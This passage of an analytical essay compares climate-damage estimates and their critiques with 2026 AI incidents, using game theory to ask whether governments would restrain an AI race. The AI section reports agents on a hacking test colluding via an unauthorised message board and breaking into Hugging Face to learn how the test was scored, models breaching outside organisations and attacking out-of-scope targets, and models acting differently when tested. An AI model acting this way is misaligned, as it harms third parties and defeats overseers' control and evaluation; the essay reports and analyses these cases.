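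The new estimate is very uncertain. Bilal and Känzig give a 95 per cent range of $399 to $2,015 for the social cost of carbon, and in their figures the United States bears about a sixth of the damage. At the low end, its share is about $66, which is less than the cost of the cut. The study's range is therefore consistent with either of two quite different games.

Curtin and Burgess (2026) also doubt the method, arguing in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that nobody can reliably estimate economy-wide damage from historical data, because the effect of heat varies too much between places and over time. Curtin explained in a summary that Bilal and Känzig have to assume that a tenth of a degree from El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, does the same harm as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. Results from their main dataset, which begins in 1960, are sensitive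 to how one treats El Niño. Their longer dataset gives steadier results but leaves out many of the countries most exposed to heat. Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño, so the dispute is partly about how to exclude it.

Astier et al. (2026) compared several such methods, including this one. Each has to assume something about how a hot year in one country affects its trading partners, and Astier et al. consider these assumptions "not grounded in theory". In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) found that studies' estimates of US losses were lower and closer together once they all used the same assumptions about growth and warming.

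Another alarming estimate came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* in April 2024. It put the damage from climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. A network of central banks had based its climate scenarios on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Critics then found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and the original estimate did not hold up. Without that country, the results were in line with earlier, much lower estimates.

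Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). Their revised analysis, which they planned to submit for review, lowered the expected income loss after 26 years only from 19 to 17 per cent but widened the range of uncertainty. Christof Schötz, who wrote one of the critiques, said the revision still left out links between regions with similar economies and so overstated how much the data could show.

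None of these critics claims that warming is harmless. But if removing one country's data can change an estimate this much, a government has good reason to hesitate before acting on it, and a government that does not want to act has an easy excuse.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* draws on different research to argue that mitigation is no longer a sacrifice. Climate models now suggest that a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels would noticeably slow warming within two decades, so people alive today would benefit. This weakens the argument that voters would be paying for benefits only their grandchildren would see. It does less to reduce the incentive to free ride, because most of the benefit to any one country would still come from other countries' cuts.

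### What the 2026 AI incidents revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

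Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

People who already feared that AI would be hard to control took the incident as confirmation. Others could reasonably blame poor test design, which engineers know how to fix. Such an incident may change a government's mind only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is fundamentally hard to control. It thinks an incident like this would be 90 per cent likely if that were true, and 60 per cent likely if the only problem were careless testing. After the incident, its estimate should rise from 20 to only 27 per cent.

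The 1987 ozone flights were much more decisive. If CFCs had been harmless, scientists would have had very little chance of finding chlorine monoxide and ozone moving so closely in opposite directions. Putting that chance at 2 per cent, instead of the 60 per cent in the example, raises the estimate to 92 per cent.

The incidents were also evidence of what AI can do. Several hundred agents able to break into a technology company together would interest military planners. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*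 (2026). The newer model was better at hacking and also more likely to go beyond its assignment, much as Bravo produced a bigger explosion and also more fallout.

A discovery that raises both the value of a head start and the danger of a race may make restraint harder. In the RAND model, a country in an assurance game should hold back if it is at least *h*/*c* sure that its rival will too, where *h* is the value of a head start and *c* is the danger of a race. If *h* is 3 and *c* is 4, it has to be 75 per cent sure. If a discovery adds 2 to both, it has to be 83 per cent sure, even though a race is now more dangerous.

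The attack also gave outsiders reason to doubt that AI companies can quickly detect what their own systems have done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. A government can hardly promise a rival that its companies' systems will stay within limits if the companies take days to notice when those systems exceed them.

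There is little sign that the incidents changed the American government's view of the race. By mid-September President Trump had rejected safety guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the investigation may not have been a response to the attack.

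The planned warning channel between Washington and Beijing is the best evidence that either government took the incidents seriously. It suggests both now worry more about accidents. But either could still think losing the race would be worse, and no published document shows which outcome either government fears more.

Experts disagree about AI far more than they did about ozone after 1988. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the typical respondent saw a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The survey predates the AI systems of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. This disagreement matters because governments that consult different experts may conclude they are in different games. In an earlier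 example, the race changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the risk of catastrophe from a single racer passed 20 per cent.

No one knows, also, how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it. Like the students who did not know how many chips they needed, each company can tell itself that one more training run adds little to the risk.

Researchers have good measurements of AI's abilities, such as how long a task a model can complete, but these mostly indicate the potential gains from AI. They have no record of its dangers comparable to the ozone record from Halley Bay, where scientists had used the same type of instrument since the 1950s and no CFC company controlled the results. A count of AI incidents depends on what companies notice and choose to disclose, and it may also rise simply because more people are using AI.

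Tests like the British one are closer to the ozone measurements. The institute can repeat them on each new model, and they measure behaviour that nobody asked for. But this result comes from one kind of simulated task with the safeguards off, and a model, unlike the ozone layer, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.
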